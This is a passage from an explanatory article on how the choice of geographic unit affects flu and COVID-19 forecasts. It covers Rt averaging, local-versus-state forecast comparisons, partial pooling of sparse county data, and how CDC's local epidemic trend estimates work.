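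Privacy rules that withhold counts below 11 cause another kind of gap. A hospital with 300 emergency visits a week, for example, has no published flu figure until flu reaches 3.7% of visits, so the early rise, which would be most useful to a forecaster, is missing. Treating the withheld counts as zeros is worse, because flu then seems to jump from nothing to 3.7% in a week. Publishing figures for larger areas protects privacy without leaving blanks, but it removes the local detail.

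People travel between areas, so a case may be reported in a different area from where the infection happened. *Mind the scales* (Lee, Asher and colleagues, 2016) warns against confusing precise locations with accurate ones for this reason. Suppose ten infectious people in a town infect eight others there, while four more residents catch flu at work in a nearby city. The town records 12 new infections, and an analyst who assumes they all happened locally will estimate Rt at 1.2. Rt within the town is 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink without the infections from the city.

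Adding data from neighbouring areas has not reliably improved forecasts. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026) tested forecasts of COVID-19 cases seven days ahead for US states and for 295 hospital referral regions, which are health-care markets that can cross state borders. At both scales, the best model that used neighbouring areas did worse than repeating the last observed value.

### Sudden local outbreaks

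Flu can also take off in one place while it declines in the surrounding area. A person with flu usually infects one or two others, but the virus can suddenly spread much faster once it gets into a school, as the epidemic modeller Samuel Scarpino told Northeastern University. Figures for a larger area may not show such a rise. *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* (Parag and Donnelly, 2022) showed that a region's Rt is a weighted average of the values in its parts. Parts that have had more infections recently get more weight, so a new outbreak gets little weight while it is still small.

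Suppose one county has an Rt of 1.5 but accounts for only 10% of the region's recent infections, and Rt is 0.8 everywhere else. The regional value is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.87, which suggests the epidemic is shrinking. Similarly, county and state Rt curves differed widely early in the COVID-19 pandemic because local outbreaks rose and fell at different times, as Bhora, Parag and colleagues found in *Evaluating Coarse-graining of the SIR Model Across Spatial Scales*.

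A separate estimate for each county avoids this averaging but is based on fewer infections. In Parag and Donnelly's model, the smallest possible standard error of Rt is about √(Rt/λ), where λ is the number of new infections expected if Rt were exactly 1. If λ is 25 in the growing county, its Rt of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.24, so the rise is detectable but the estimate is rough. For the whole region, λ is 250 and the standard error is only 0.06. An official relying on the regional estimate would be confident that infections were falling, even while they grew by half each generation in that county.

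Parag and Donnelly simulated epidemics of five diseases with perfect case reporting and found that detecting a rise in Rt above 1 took at least five to ten times longer than detecting a fall below 1. Rises are harder to detect mainly because they tend to begin when there are few cases, whereas the control measures that bring Rt down usually start when there are many. Parag and Donnelly conclude that it may be worth responding early to a suspected rise and accepting some false alarms, depending on what the response costs.

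### Limits that better data cannot remove

Some uncertainty would remain even if forecasters knew exactly how infectious a disease was. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* examined a simple model in which each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so every outbreak eventually dies out. In this model, the standard deviation of an outbreak's final size is larger than the average size unless each case infects fewer than about 0.41 others on average.

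Chance variation in how many people each case infects matters most in small places. If one infected person arrives in a town, the outcome depends on whether that person happens to infect nobody or several people. If 100 infected people arrive in different parts of a state, some chains of infection die out and others grow, so the total number of cases is much more predictable. If the 100 chains are independent, the standard deviation of the total, relative to its average, is a tenth of what it is for one chain.

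Chance also mattered in a model of an outbreak in a large city. Penn and colleagues modelled the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Hong Kong, using the upper end of their estimates of transmission. They found that, with the same rates, the outbreak could have died out by chance or grown to more than six times its actual size. In their model, present uncertainty carries over into later weeks, so a forecast that allows only for uncertainty about the transmission rate becomes more overconfident the further ahead it extends.

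Forecasting is still possible despite these results. In *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, Scarpino and Petri (2019) measured how often the same patterns of rises and falls recurred in weekly US state data for nine diseases. Most single outbreaks were predictable by this measure, but predictability was lower over longer periods and differed between diseases and states. They did not test counties or cities, where the figures are noisier.

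Better surveillance can make forecasts useful further ahead, but only up to a point. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes simulations by Holme and Takaguchi in which the forecaster knew the exact state of every individual. The epidemic's course still quickly became hard to predict, because nobody could know in advance who would infect whom.

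## Choosing the geographic unit: what comparisons across scales found

Flu is usually harder to predict for a county than for a state, however good the model, but a county may still do better with its own forecast than with the state's. Suppose a state forecast typically misses the state's figure by 0.5 percentage points, and a county forecast misses the county's figure by 1 point. If flu in the county follows a different course from flu elsewhere in the state, the state forecast might miss the county's figure by 2 points, twice the error of the county's own forecast.

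Forecasters can predict small areas less accurately than large ones even when a local forecast predicts an area better than a state forecast applied to it, as in the example. An official choosing between a county forecast and a state forecast needs to know which will come closer to what happens in the county. How hard counties are to predict matters for deciding how far to trust the chosen forecast.

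COVID-19 case forecasts had a poor record in small counties, but that doesn't show a state forecast would have served those counties any better.

### How accuracy changes with size

Forecasts of hospital admissions tend to get worse as places get smaller. White and León scored archived state and national forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which measures error relative to the size of the figure. The ensembles generally did better for larger populations and where the data followed a more regular pattern. In the 2022–23 COVID-19 season, the ensemble's error on this scale fell from about 26% where the data were least regular to 14% where they were most regular. The baseline, which repeats last week's figure, improved much less, so the ensemble's advantage over it was smallest in the places with the noisiest data.

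Population size only partly explains differences in forecast accuracy. Kim and colleagues point out that published FluSight evaluations show no simple relationship between a state's population and the accuracy of its forecasts.

Counties vary in size far more than states do. From February 2021 to February 2022, California's health department collected several modelling groups' forecasts of the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital in each county. The combined forecast's errors, measured as a share of each county's normal hospital capacity, were larger and more variable in small counties. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an error of two patients is 8% of capacity in a county with 25 beds and 0.2% in a county with 1,000. The comparison also used only the central estimates, so forecasts for small counties did not score better for stating their uncertainty well.

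Errors also varied more during the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22, when models tended to predict too few patients but occasionally predicted far too many. The best model changed between places and waves. In Trinity County, one of California's least populous, a simple growth model did best on most dates during the Alpha and Omicron waves, while a Columbia University model did best during Delta. In a ranking that rewarded both accuracy and regular participation, the combined forecast came first in only 17 of 55 counties during Alpha and 22 during Omicron. The model with the best statewide record may therefore not be the best one for a particular county.

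### Local and state forecasts for the same area

Kim and colleagues compared local and state flu forecasts for 173 HSAs, each with more than 250,000 people, in 31 states. They made weekly forecasts from October to March for three seasons, 2022–23 to 2024–25. For each HSA, they ran the same model on the HSA's own data and on its state's data, then scored both forecasts against what happened in the HSA. The model combines many small decision trees, each added to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and estimates the median and the ends of the intervals separately.

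| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas where the local forecast had the lower WIS | 98.8% | 90.8% | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Average reduction in WIS from using local data | 39.2% | 19.6% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Areas where the local median had the smaller average error | 96.0% | 76.3% | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Average error of the local median (points) | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
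| Average error of the state median (points) | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Coverage of local 95% intervals | 91% | 83% | 78% | 72% |
| Coverage of state 95% intervals | 59% | 61% | 61% | 58% |

At one week, the local forecast had the better WIS in all but two of the 173 areas. At four weeks, the local median was more accurate in 92 areas, only slightly more than half. The effect of using local data at four weeks also varied widely, ranging from a 35% lower WIS to a 21% higher one across 95% of areas.

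Since the medians were almost equally good at four weeks, much of the local forecasts' remaining advantage in WIS probably comes from their intervals. Flu percentages fluctuate less in a state than in one of its HSAs, so intervals based on state data are too narrow for the HSA. They missed about 40% of outcomes at every horizon. The local intervals were much better at one week but got worse further ahead. At four weeks they missed 28% of outcomes instead of the intended 5%, so the upper end isn't a reliable worst case for a hospital.

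Kim and colleagues made these "local" forecasts with one model trained on pooled data from all the HSAs and states, rather than a separate model for each HSA. A county that fitted a model to three seasons of its own data might not see the same gain. For each season tested, they also trained the model on the other two seasons, including later ones, whose data a forecaster would not have had at the time. This applied to both local and state forecasts, so it probably didn't favour either much, but both may look more accurate than they would have been in practice.

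A fairer test of practical accuracy would use forecasts made in real time. For 2025–26, epiENGAGE asked teams in the Flu MetroCast Hub to submit state forecasts as well as local ones, and set out in advance how it would compare the two at the end of the season.

Local data helped most in HSAs that held a small share of their state's population, especially highly urban ones, and in states with many metropolitan areas. This makes sense because a state average is least representative of a small part of a state that has several separate epidemics. Kim and colleagues used these relationships to estimate how much local forecasts would help one week ahead. The estimated gains were largest in California, Texas and parts of the Southeast, and smaller in sparsely populated and more uniform regions. They warn that neighbouring HSAs are not fully independent, so the relationships may be less certain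 than the statistics suggest.

### How much of the gain could an official get by adjusting the state forecast?

The comparison assumed that officials would apply the state forecast to their area unchanged. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, officials might instead adjust it to match recent local data, keeping only its trend. For example, if flu causes 4% of emergency visits in the state and 6% locally, a state forecast of 5% for next week would, if applied unchanged, imply a local drop. Adding the expected 1-point rise to the local figure gives 7%, and multiplying the forecast by 1.5, the current ratio of the local figure to the state's, gives 7.5%. If next week's local figure turns out to be 7%, the unadjusted forecast is wrong by 2 points and the adjusted ones by at most half a point.

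Kim and colleagues didn't test this adjustment, but their results suggest that it could account for much of the one-week gain. When they repeated the comparison with a baseline that predicts no change, local data gave a similar advantage. Local data can improve only the starting level and interval width of such a forecast, and an official who has last week's local figure already knows the level.

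The advantage of local data also roughly halved with each additional week ahead. Local data reduced the average error of the median by 0.31 points at one week, 0.17 at two, just under 0.10 at three and 0.05 at four. This suggests that the advantage came mainly from knowing the current level, as in the previous section's example. If the local model were mainly better at predicting the direction of change, its advantage should fade less as the changes accumulate. This evidence is indirect, and only a comparison that included adjusted state forecasts could show how much a local model adds.

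Adjustment won't help where the local trend differs from the state's. In the example above, if local flu has already peaked and falls to 5%, the adjusted forecasts of 7% and 7.5% point in the wrong direction. In 2023–24, the Des Moines region would have had this problem for the nine weeks between its peak and Iowa's. Adjusting the level also doesn't make the intervals wide enough for a smaller area. An official would have to widen them, for example based on how far similar adjusted forecasts missed in past seasons.

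The adjustment also requires a state forecast and local data for the same measure. This has become easier for COVID-19 since June 2025, when the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency visits, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. In a small area, the latest figure may be mostly noise, so an average of the last two or three weeks may be a better starting point. However, that average lags when flu is rising quickly.

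### Splitting a state forecast between counties

Earlier studies are useful mainly for understanding why the choice of area matters. They used other diseases, models and data, so they are a poor guide to how much local data would help today.

*Globally local* (Gopalakrishnan, Pethe and colleagues, 2021) fitted the same COVID-19 model to US counties, clusters of counties and whole states, using data from January to early August 2020. The model divides people into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and assumes that everyone in an area mixes evenly. The study divided state forecasts among counties by population, so a county with 10% of a state's residents got 10% of its predicted cases.

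Splitting a state forecast among its counties predicted cases less accurately than modelling each county directly. The percentage error was 3.3 times as large one week ahead and 2.3 times as large four weeks ahead. Splitting cluster forecasts worked better, with errors 1.8 and 1.6 times as large at the same horizons. For deaths, splitting the state forecast gave an error 20.6 times as large one week ahead.

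That last figure, a factor of 3.3, overstates what a county would gain over a sensible use of the state forecast, because the model predicted cumulative deaths. Suppose a state has had 1,000 deaths and a county with 10% of its population has had 20. The county model starts from 20, while the state forecast split by population starts from 100, which is five times too high. An official who knew the county's total would not use the split forecast. Splitting cases by population has a milder version of the same fault, and splitting them by each county's recent share of cases would have been a fairer test.

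The same work shows that a small area can be harder to model and still need its own forecast. The model's average error in fitting past data was under 4% for states and just over 10% for counties. But the county model predicted county cases much better than the state forecast split among counties did. IBM, whose staff developed the model, and Tampa General Hospital, which used it, funded the work.

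### Predicting a large area from its parts

Local forecasts can also improve the forecast for a larger area. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues added up their county forecasts to predict state cases, the error at all four horizons was about 30% lower than when they modelled the state directly. Adding up clusters worked about as well as adding up counties. For deaths, the choice of unit made little difference in the first two weeks.

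Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, found a similar result for flu. They used rapid test results from clinics, doctors' offices and hospitals in 57 counties, grouped into ten clusters, over three seasons starting in 2016–17. They forecast each cluster's total in three ways. One fitted a model to the total, another fitted each county separately and added up the forecasts, and the third fitted all the counties together and allowed infections to pass between them. Adding up the separate county forecasts worked better than fitting the total, and the linked model generally did best.

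A likely reason is that county epidemics start at different times. If one county peaks in week 5 and its neighbour in week 8, their total rises more slowly and has a broader peak than either. A model that treats the two counties as a single population will fit that shape as one slow epidemic and extrapolate it wrongly. In the flu data, incidence stayed above half its peak for an average of 6.05 weeks in counties and 6.48 weeks in clusters. The difference is small, as expected for counties close together.

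A state that needs only one total, for example to order vaccines, may still benefit from county forecasts. But it can't simply add up the ends of the county intervals to get the range for the total. If the forecast for each of two counties is 100 patients, give or take 20, their total is 200, give or take 40, only if both forecasts are always off in the same direction by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the total is 200, give or take about 28.

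The flu counties also had unusually plentiful data. Of 1,258 counties with any test results, only 136 had at least 250 tests in every season and reported regularly. By 2018–19, 541 counties met the standard for that season. The finding applies to counties like these and doesn't show that adding up forecasts for very small counties would work.

The choice of measure also made a large difference. Two weeks ahead, the best model typically gave a probability of about 24% to a range around the actual number of positive influenza A tests, but only 8% to an equivalent range for the total number of tests. Forecasts of positive tests ten weeks ahead even scored better than forecasts of all tests two weeks ahead. An agency with noisy local forecasts might therefore look for a more specific measure before giving up local detail. HCPLive's *Scaling Data Important for Creating Localized Influenza Forecasts*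 describes a similar result from Morita and colleagues, who tested flu forecasts for Indiana and for one county each in Indiana and Arizona. Accuracy differed significantly between types of data and between settings of the forecasting system.

### When links between areas help

Forecasters who divide a city or state into smaller areas must also decide whether to model each area on its own or let infections spread between them. Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, tested both approaches for the city's five boroughs and for 42 neighbourhoods of roughly 200,000 people each. The study covered seven outbreaks between 2008 and 2013, including two waves of the 2009 flu pandemic. The linked model used population density and distance to simulate weekday commuting.

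A forecast of an outbreak's start counted as accurate if it was within a week. A forecast of duration had to be within two weeks and a forecast of total flu within 20%, and both counted only if the start was also right. The table shows how much linking the areas raised or lowered accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Start | Duration | Total flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boroughs, ordinary seasons | +2.4 | −3.6 | −5.4 |
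| Boroughs, 2009 pandemic | +0.9 | +8.3 | +14 |
| Neighbourhoods, ordinary seasons | +7.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| Neighbourhoods, 2009 pandemic | −2.5 | −2.3 | −1.6 |

Averaged over all outbreaks, linking areas slightly improved borough forecasts but worsened neighbourhood forecasts of everything except the outbreak's start. Borough forecasts of duration and total flu improved only in the pandemic, when flu moved through the city quickly and the boroughs' figures reinforced one another. In ordinary seasons, linking areas made both forecasts worse, even for boroughs.

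Data from other neighbourhoods are more useful at the start of an outbreak, when the virus has to arrive from somewhere else. In ordinary seasons, linking neighbourhoods in the model improved forecasts of a start up to five weeks away by 14 points. Once flu is established in a neighbourhood, it spreads mainly among the people there, and data from elsewhere are less relevant. Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons why such data can then make forecasts worse. Neighbourhoods may differ in ways that commuting doesn't explain, such as the number of schoolchildren or how readily people seek care. Data from each of the 41 other neighbourhoods also add random errors. When the researchers smoothed the figures over three or five weeks, the linked model's performance came much closer to that of the separate models, which supports the second explanation.

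The New York data also show that smaller units don't always provide more information about timing. Flu rose and fell almost together in the five boroughs, with an average correlation of 0.96, so borough forecasts mainly help show where flu will be more intense. Among neighbourhoods, correlations were as low as 0.35 and peaks could be weeks apart. An official who wants to time an action differently across the city would need neighbourhood forecasts, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether those would beat a citywide forecast applied to each neighbourhood.

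Turtle and colleagues found that linking counties in their model helped the forecasts, but they could not determine from the data how strong the links were. More recent COVID-19 tests found no benefit from using data from neighbouring areas. The safest approach is therefore to start by modelling areas separately and add links only if they improve forecasts of past seasons.

### A procedure for choosing a unit

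An agency can choose its forecast area in six steps.

1. Identify the smallest area in which the action could differ from the action next door. Finer detail than that won't affect the decision.

2. Plot several past seasons for that area against the larger area that already has a forecast. If the two curves peak together and differ only in height, an adjusted forecast for the larger area will probably do. If they often peak weeks apart, a local forecast has more to offer.

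3. Check whether the local data can support a forecast. The break-even number of visits from the previous section, with an allowance for clustered cases, gives a rough minimum. Check too that the same hospitals have reported throughout.

4. Test the options on past seasons, at the horizon the decision requires. They should include the unadjusted state forecast, the same forecast adjusted to recent local figures, a local baseline and a local model. Wherever possible, use the data as they stood at the time, before later corrections.

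5. Score every option against the figures for the area where the action will happen, using both WIS and coverage. If the local model doesn't win, merge the area with neighbours that tend to peak at the same time and test again. A forecast for the merged area will almost always look better against the merged total, but that only shows that larger areas are easier to predict.

6. Repeat the test when reporting changes, and otherwise after each season. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that the best compromise between noise and detail can vary between places and shift as reporting improves. Early in the pandemic, for example, the public data showed no cases or deaths in the Bronx while the epidemic grew exponentially in the boroughs around it. Merging the Bronx with its neighbours would have been sensible then, but not necessarily a year later.

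Three past seasons contain only three epidemics, and the weeks within each are closely related, so the test can't reliably separate two options that score within a few percent of each other. In that case, the agency should choose the one that is easier to maintain. An agency may also need different units for different decisions. The hospital catchment suits bed planning, for example, but a school district may cover only part of it.

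### Places too small to forecast alone

Kim and colleagues excluded HSAs with fewer than 250,000 people from their comparison. Flu in smaller HSAs deviated more from the state trend, partly because of real differences and partly because of noise. A local forecast might therefore help these places most, but they also have the least reliable data for making one. The 39% gain at one week can't be assumed to apply to them.

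Many rural areas also have fewer forecasts to choose from. One of the most accurate models in California's COVID-19 collection didn't cover any county in the state's rural northern health region. Three of the state's 58 counties had no usable hospital forecasts or data, partly because some counties have no major hospital.

The most direct remedy is to merge small neighbouring areas. Turtle and colleagues suggest combining nearby counties with few tests into a "super-county", which would also let them use data they had to discard. North Carolina's public health division already does something similar by grouping counties into flu regions, with 25 counties in the north-eastern region and seven in the south-eastern one.

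How much merging counties helps depends on how similar they are. Suppose a rural county records 150 emergency visits a week, about 4% of them for flu, and its underlying flu percentage typically differs from the state's by 1 percentage point. The county's own figure has a typical chance error of 1.6 points, so the state figure is a better guide. Merging six such counties gives 900 visits and reduces the chance error to 0.65 points. If each county's underlying percentage typically differs from the group's by 0.5 points, the group figure's total error for one county is √(0.65² + 0.5²) = 0.82 points, which is smaller than the error from using either the county or the state figure.

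| Figure used for the county | Typical error, pure chance | Typical error, three times the chance variance |
|---|---|---|
| County's own | 1.60 | 2.77 |
| Six-county group | 0.82 | 1.24 |
| State | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the errors if clustering of cases triples the chance variance. The state figure then becomes the most accurate of the three, and the group would need more counties or an average over several weeks. These errors are for the present level, not for a forecast.

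Counties grouped only to train a model needn't be neighbours. *Fine-Grained Forecasting of COVID-19 Trends at the County Level* describes a model trained first on data from across the country and then tuned for groups of counties with similar epidemics. A small county still gets its own forecast, which draws on data from similar counties, but the noise in its latest figures remains.

If no local or regional forecast passes the test, a trend estimate may still be possible. *Small-Area Effective Reproductive Number Estimates and Machine Learning Forecasting of EHR Outcomes* describes how researchers in South Carolina estimated Rt for counties and postal-code areas with few cases. They smoothed standard estimates using data from nearby areas and data on each population's social and demographic make-up. The results were stable partly because of the smoothing, which can also hide a real outbreak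 in one small place.

White and León suggest that forecasts for small populations may need an explicit disclaimer, though those for large metropolitan areas may not. In a county with a single small emergency department, health officials can use the regional forecast to judge where flu is likely heading over the next few weeks, and the department's own reports to detect a local outbreak. If the two disagree, officials may learn within minutes, by calling the hospital, whether the county has an outbreak at a school or just a few extra patients.

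## Building local forecasts from sparse data

A small county's own figure is noisy, and the state figure may not reflect local conditions. A weighted average of the two is usually more accurate than either. Statisticians call this partial pooling because each area's estimate comes partly from its own data and partly from data on other areas. CDC uses a more elaborate version to estimate local epidemic trends.

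### How much weight to give the local figure

Consider again an area where flu causes about 4% of emergency visits, in a state where local levels typically differ from the state's by t = 1 percentage point. Let v be the variance that chance adds to the local figure, which is p(1 − p)/n for n independent visits. If the local figure gets weight w and the state figure gets the rest, the expected squared error of the average is

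w²v + (1 − w)²t²

The first term is the noise that comes in with the local data. The second is the error from treating the area as if it were like the rest of the state. Their sum is smallest when

w = t²/(t² + v)

With 200 visits a week, the local figure's variance v is 1.92 squared percentage points, so its weight w is 1/2.92 = 0.34. The pooled estimate has a typical error of 0.81 points, compared with 1.39 for the local figure alone and 1.00 for the state figure. If the area records 7% in a week when the state is at 4%, the pooled estimate is 0.34 × 7 + 0.66 × 4 = 5.0%.

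| Visits a week | Weight on local figure | Error, local alone | Error, state alone | Error, pooled | Error, pooled, three times the chance variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.34 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 384 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 1,152 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Pooling helps most near the break-even point of 384 visits, where it cuts the error by 29%. With 5,000 visits, it barely improves on the local figure. The last column allows for clustered cases, with the weights recalculated for the noisier data. For an area with 200 visits, pooling then gives an error only 8% lower than the state figure would.

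An agency can estimate t from the recorded figures of many areas. These figures vary partly because the areas really differ and partly by chance, so their variance is about t² + v, and subtracting v leaves t². The agency has to repeat this estimate during the season because t changes. When flu causes only 1% of visits and t is 0.25 points, the weight on the 200-visit area's own figure falls to 0.11, and its pooled estimate is close to the state's. When an epidemic reaches some areas weeks before others, t grows, and weights calculated in a quiet month would count local figures too little.

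Data from earlier weeks can also reduce the noise. Averaging three weeks gives the same area 600 visits, which raises w to 0.61 and lowers the pooled error to 0.62 points, provided flu is steady. If flu is rising by a point a week, the three-week average is a point below the current level. Fitting a smooth curve that can slope upwards avoids much of this lag, though the curve may overshoot near a peak.

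The pooled figure is also a better starting point for adjusting a state forecast for a local area. Suppose the state figure is forecast to rise from 4% to 5%. Adding that 1-point rise to the area's recorded 7% gives 8%, but much of the 7% may be noise. Adding it to the pooled 5.0% instead gives 6.0%.

### When one area really is different

The formula minimizes the average error across many areas, so it can be inaccurate in an unusual one. Suppose an outbreak pushes one area's true level to 8% while the state stays at 4%. With 200 visits and the weights above, the pooled estimate will average 5.4%. Its typical error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the local figure alone.

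In this example, pooling does worse than the local figure when the area's true level is above about 6.5%. If local differences follow a bell curve, an area's level is that far above the state's less than 1% of the time. Pooling therefore does clearly better in an evaluation over several seasons, but its rare failures include the local outbreaks that an official most wants to know about.

Comparing the raw count with the expected count can catch many local surges that pooling hides. If 8% of an area's 200 visits are for flu, it has about 16 flu patients, while the state's rate of 4% would imply eight. If visits are independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more less than 1% of the time. A health department can therefore use the pooled figure for routine planning and call the hospital when the raw count is far above what that figure implies.

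### CDC's local trend estimates

Since June 2026, CDC has published weekly trend estimates of flu, COVID-19 and RSV for Health Service Areas as well as for states and the nation. The calculation has five main steps.

1. CDC collects daily emergency department visits for each disease. It assumes that these visits are a steady share of infections, which may not hold when a new variant causes more severe illness or people change how readily they seek care. Staff also look for sudden changes in the total number of visits reported. They may drop an odd value, leave out a hospital or withhold the estimate.

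2. The model corrects recent figures for late reports, using past delays, and for differences between days of the week. It also compares visits for the disease with visits for everything else. If half the hospitals stop reporting, both numbers fall by about half and the trend is unaffected. That doesn't work if the missing hospital is unusual, such as the children's hospital in the earlier example, so staff still have to check which hospitals are reporting.

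3. The model fits smooth curves to all the counties in a state at once. This is where the partial pooling happens. A county with few visits stays close to the pattern of the others, while a large county has more influence on the shared estimate. Counties across the state line also contribute if people commute between them, and stronger commuting links give them more weight.

4. The model extends the curves two weeks into the future.

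5. It shifts the curves back by the average time between infection and an emergency visit, which turns visits into estimated infections, and calculates Rt.

The published estimate describes the present, but producing it requires a two-week forecast. Someone infected with flu today who needs emergency care will typically arrive in about five days, so today's infections have to be estimated from visits that haven't happened yet. Uncertainty about visits over the next week or so therefore adds to the uncertainty about the current trend.

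Rt then comes from the renewal equation. If I(t) is the number of new infections on day t, and ω(s) is the probability that someone infects another person s days after being infected, then

Rt = I(t) / [ω(1) × I(t − 1) + ω(2) × I(t − 2) + …]

The denominator is a weighted average of the earlier infections that could have caused today's. If there are 110 new infections today and the weighted average is 100, Rt is 1.1. The last column of the table shows what Rt would be for each disease if infections grew by 20% a week, calculated from the intervals CDC uses.

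| Disease | Average time from infection to emergency visit | Average time from one infection to the next | Rt if infections grow 20% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | about 5 days | 3.5 days | 1.09 |
| COVID-19 | about 8 days | 2.9 days | 1.08 |
| RSV | about 10 days | 8.4 days | 1.24 |

Each round of infection takes longer for RSV than for flu, so RSV needs a higher Rt to grow at the same weekly rate. An RSV Rt estimate of 1.24 therefore doesn't mean that RSV is spreading faster than flu at 1.09. RSV estimates also depend on a longer stretch of forecast visits.

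CDC combines county results into HSA estimates, and those into state estimates, so a gap in one county's data has little effect on the state estimate. The same method could produce estimates for other groups of counties, such as North Carolina's flu regions.

### Reading a local estimate next to the state's

CDC publishes the probability that infections are growing, which depends on both Rt and its uncertainty. In October 2026, the probability that flu infections were growing was over 99% for Missouri as a whole, 77% for a group of seven counties around Jefferson City and 58% for counties northwest of Columbia (Halliburton, 2026, *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*).

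These numbers may reflect less certain estimates of Rt in the two smaller areas rather than slower growth of flu. If Rt is estimated at 1.15 in both a state and one of its HSAs, with a standard error of 0.05 for the state and 0.2 for the HSA, the probability of growth is 99.9% for the state and 77% for the HSA. To tell slower growth from a less certain estimate, an official has to look at the estimate of Rt and its range.

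Pooling can also make growth in a single county look less certain. In the earlier example, one county had an Rt of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.24, while Rt was 0.8 everywhere else. Based on that county's data alone, the probability that infections are growing there is about 98%. If we assume that local values of Rt typically differ from the surrounding average by 0.2, the partial pooling formula gives the county's own estimate a weight of 0.41. The pooled Rt is then 1.09, and the probability of growth falls to 71%. CDC's model sets its weights differently, but any model that moves estimates for small areas towards those of their neighbours can have this effect.

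The effect can also give early warning of outbreaks that spread along commuting routes. If infections start rising in a city, the model raises the estimate for a smaller HSA nearby before the HSA's own data show much of an increase. If the outbreak stays in the city, the higher estimate is a false alarm.

### Places without an estimate

CDC does not estimate Rt for a disease in an area that had no emergency visits for it on more than 20% of days in the past eight weeks. If flu visits occur independently at a steady rate, an area needs an average of about 11 a week to meet this requirement. That means about 280 emergency visits a week for all causes when flu accounts for 4% of them, and over 1,100 when it accounts for 1%. Many small areas will therefore have no flu estimate early in the season.

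The eight-week window also delays estimates for new outbreaks. An area with no flu patients before an outbreak would need 45 days with at least one flu visit each to meet the rule, and by then the outbreak could be past its peak. Most areas have occasional flu visits beforehand and would meet the rule sooner.

CDC also withholds an estimate when reporting has been disrupted or the model fails its reliability checks. The map in CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* marks these areas "not estimated". It marks an area "data unavailable" when the jurisdiction doesn't share data for areas that small. If a county is "not estimated", its officials can only wait or use the state estimate, but if its data are unavailable, they may be able to negotiate with the state to share them.

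### What the tests of CDC's system covered

From 2022 to 2026, CDC used a different method built with the software package EpiNow2. It estimated each state separately and took too much computing to extend to hundreds of smaller areas. In CDC's comparison for the 2024–25 respiratory season, the new model predicted emergency visits one week ahead at least as well as the estimates CDC had published using the old method.

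That comparison supports the switch for states. It can't be used to judge the accuracy of the local estimates, because the old method produced none for HSAs. CDC also found the new estimates more stable in areas with low counts. Pooling would make them more stable even if it hid real local changes, so stability alone doesn't establish accuracy.

The test with New Mexico also used the old method. According to CDC's *Partnership Spotlight*, the agency and the state's health department compared the weekly COVID-19 estimates released in summer 2024 with the final emergency department data. The estimates gave an early sign of rising transmission in May, both nationally and in New Mexico. In September, when late reports could make visits seem to fall, the estimates helped confirm that the decline was real. This is good evidence that correcting for delays is useful, but it covers only one wave of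 one disease at the national and state levels. Work on smaller areas within New Mexico was still under way.

In early October 2026, CDC launched a website that presents these trend estimates, which news coverage described as a forecasting tool. WSB-TV reported CDC's claim that the tool identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches for states, and up to a week and a half earlier for communities. WSB-TV did not describe the test that produced these figures or say how often the tool identified a peak that then didn't happen.

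Some of the lead probably comes from recognizing a peak sooner rather than predicting it before it happens. Flu infections peak when Rt falls below 1, about five days before emergency visits peak. In weekly reports, the peak becomes clear only after at least one lower week and enough time for late reports to arrive. Community data are noisier, so it takes longer to be confident that Rt has fallen below 1, which would explain the shorter lead for communities.

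A longer lead does not necessarily make the state estimate more useful to a community. In 2023–24, the Des Moines region peaked nine weeks before Iowa as a whole. Detecting the state peak three weeks in advance would still have been far too late for Des Moines, while even a few days' notice of the local peak could have helped. Where local and state peaks usually fall in the same week, the state estimate may be the better guide.

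### Do data from neighbouring areas help?

CDC's model shares information between counties based on commuting. Other researchers have tested a simpler version, in which a forecast uses data from bordering areas.

Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024), in *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?*, predicted flu-like illness two weeks ahead in the 50 US states. They trained regression models on five seasons starting in 2010 and tested them on the next four. Some models used only a state's own past figures. Others also used whether illness was rising, falling or flat in bordering states or nationwide.

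Adding data from bordering states made two of the three kinds of model slightly more accurate on average. Adding the national trend helped about as much, so the benefit probably came from having more data on the season rather than from information about neighbouring states. Hawaii's interval forecasts improved consistently even though it has no bordering states and the researchers assigned it California, Oregon and Washington instead, while forecasts for Nebraska, which borders six states, got worse.

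*SpatialEpiBench*, a larger test, compares 11 models that use data from neighbouring areas with three that don't, on 11 sets of past data for US states, Canadian provinces and Australian states. The baseline forecast repeats the last observed value, and every model beat it less than half the time. Nearly all the models also did worse than this baseline during outbreaks, when neighbouring data should be most useful, because they predicted rises that were too small or too late.

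In the one-week COVID-19 forecasts, the best neighbour-based model was less accurate than using the last value as the forecast, both for states and for the smaller hospital referral regions. Its error was 8% higher for states and 5% higher for hospital referral regions. No model in this comparison forecast individual counties or HSAs.

The results were better for diseases with a more regular season than COVID-19, because the models had more to learn from. For RSV hospitalization rates in parts of 14 states, a model that used data from neighbouring areas had 24% less error than repeating the last value, though a model without geography did better still. For flu-like illness, even repeating the figure from the same week of the previous year reduced the error by about a quarter.

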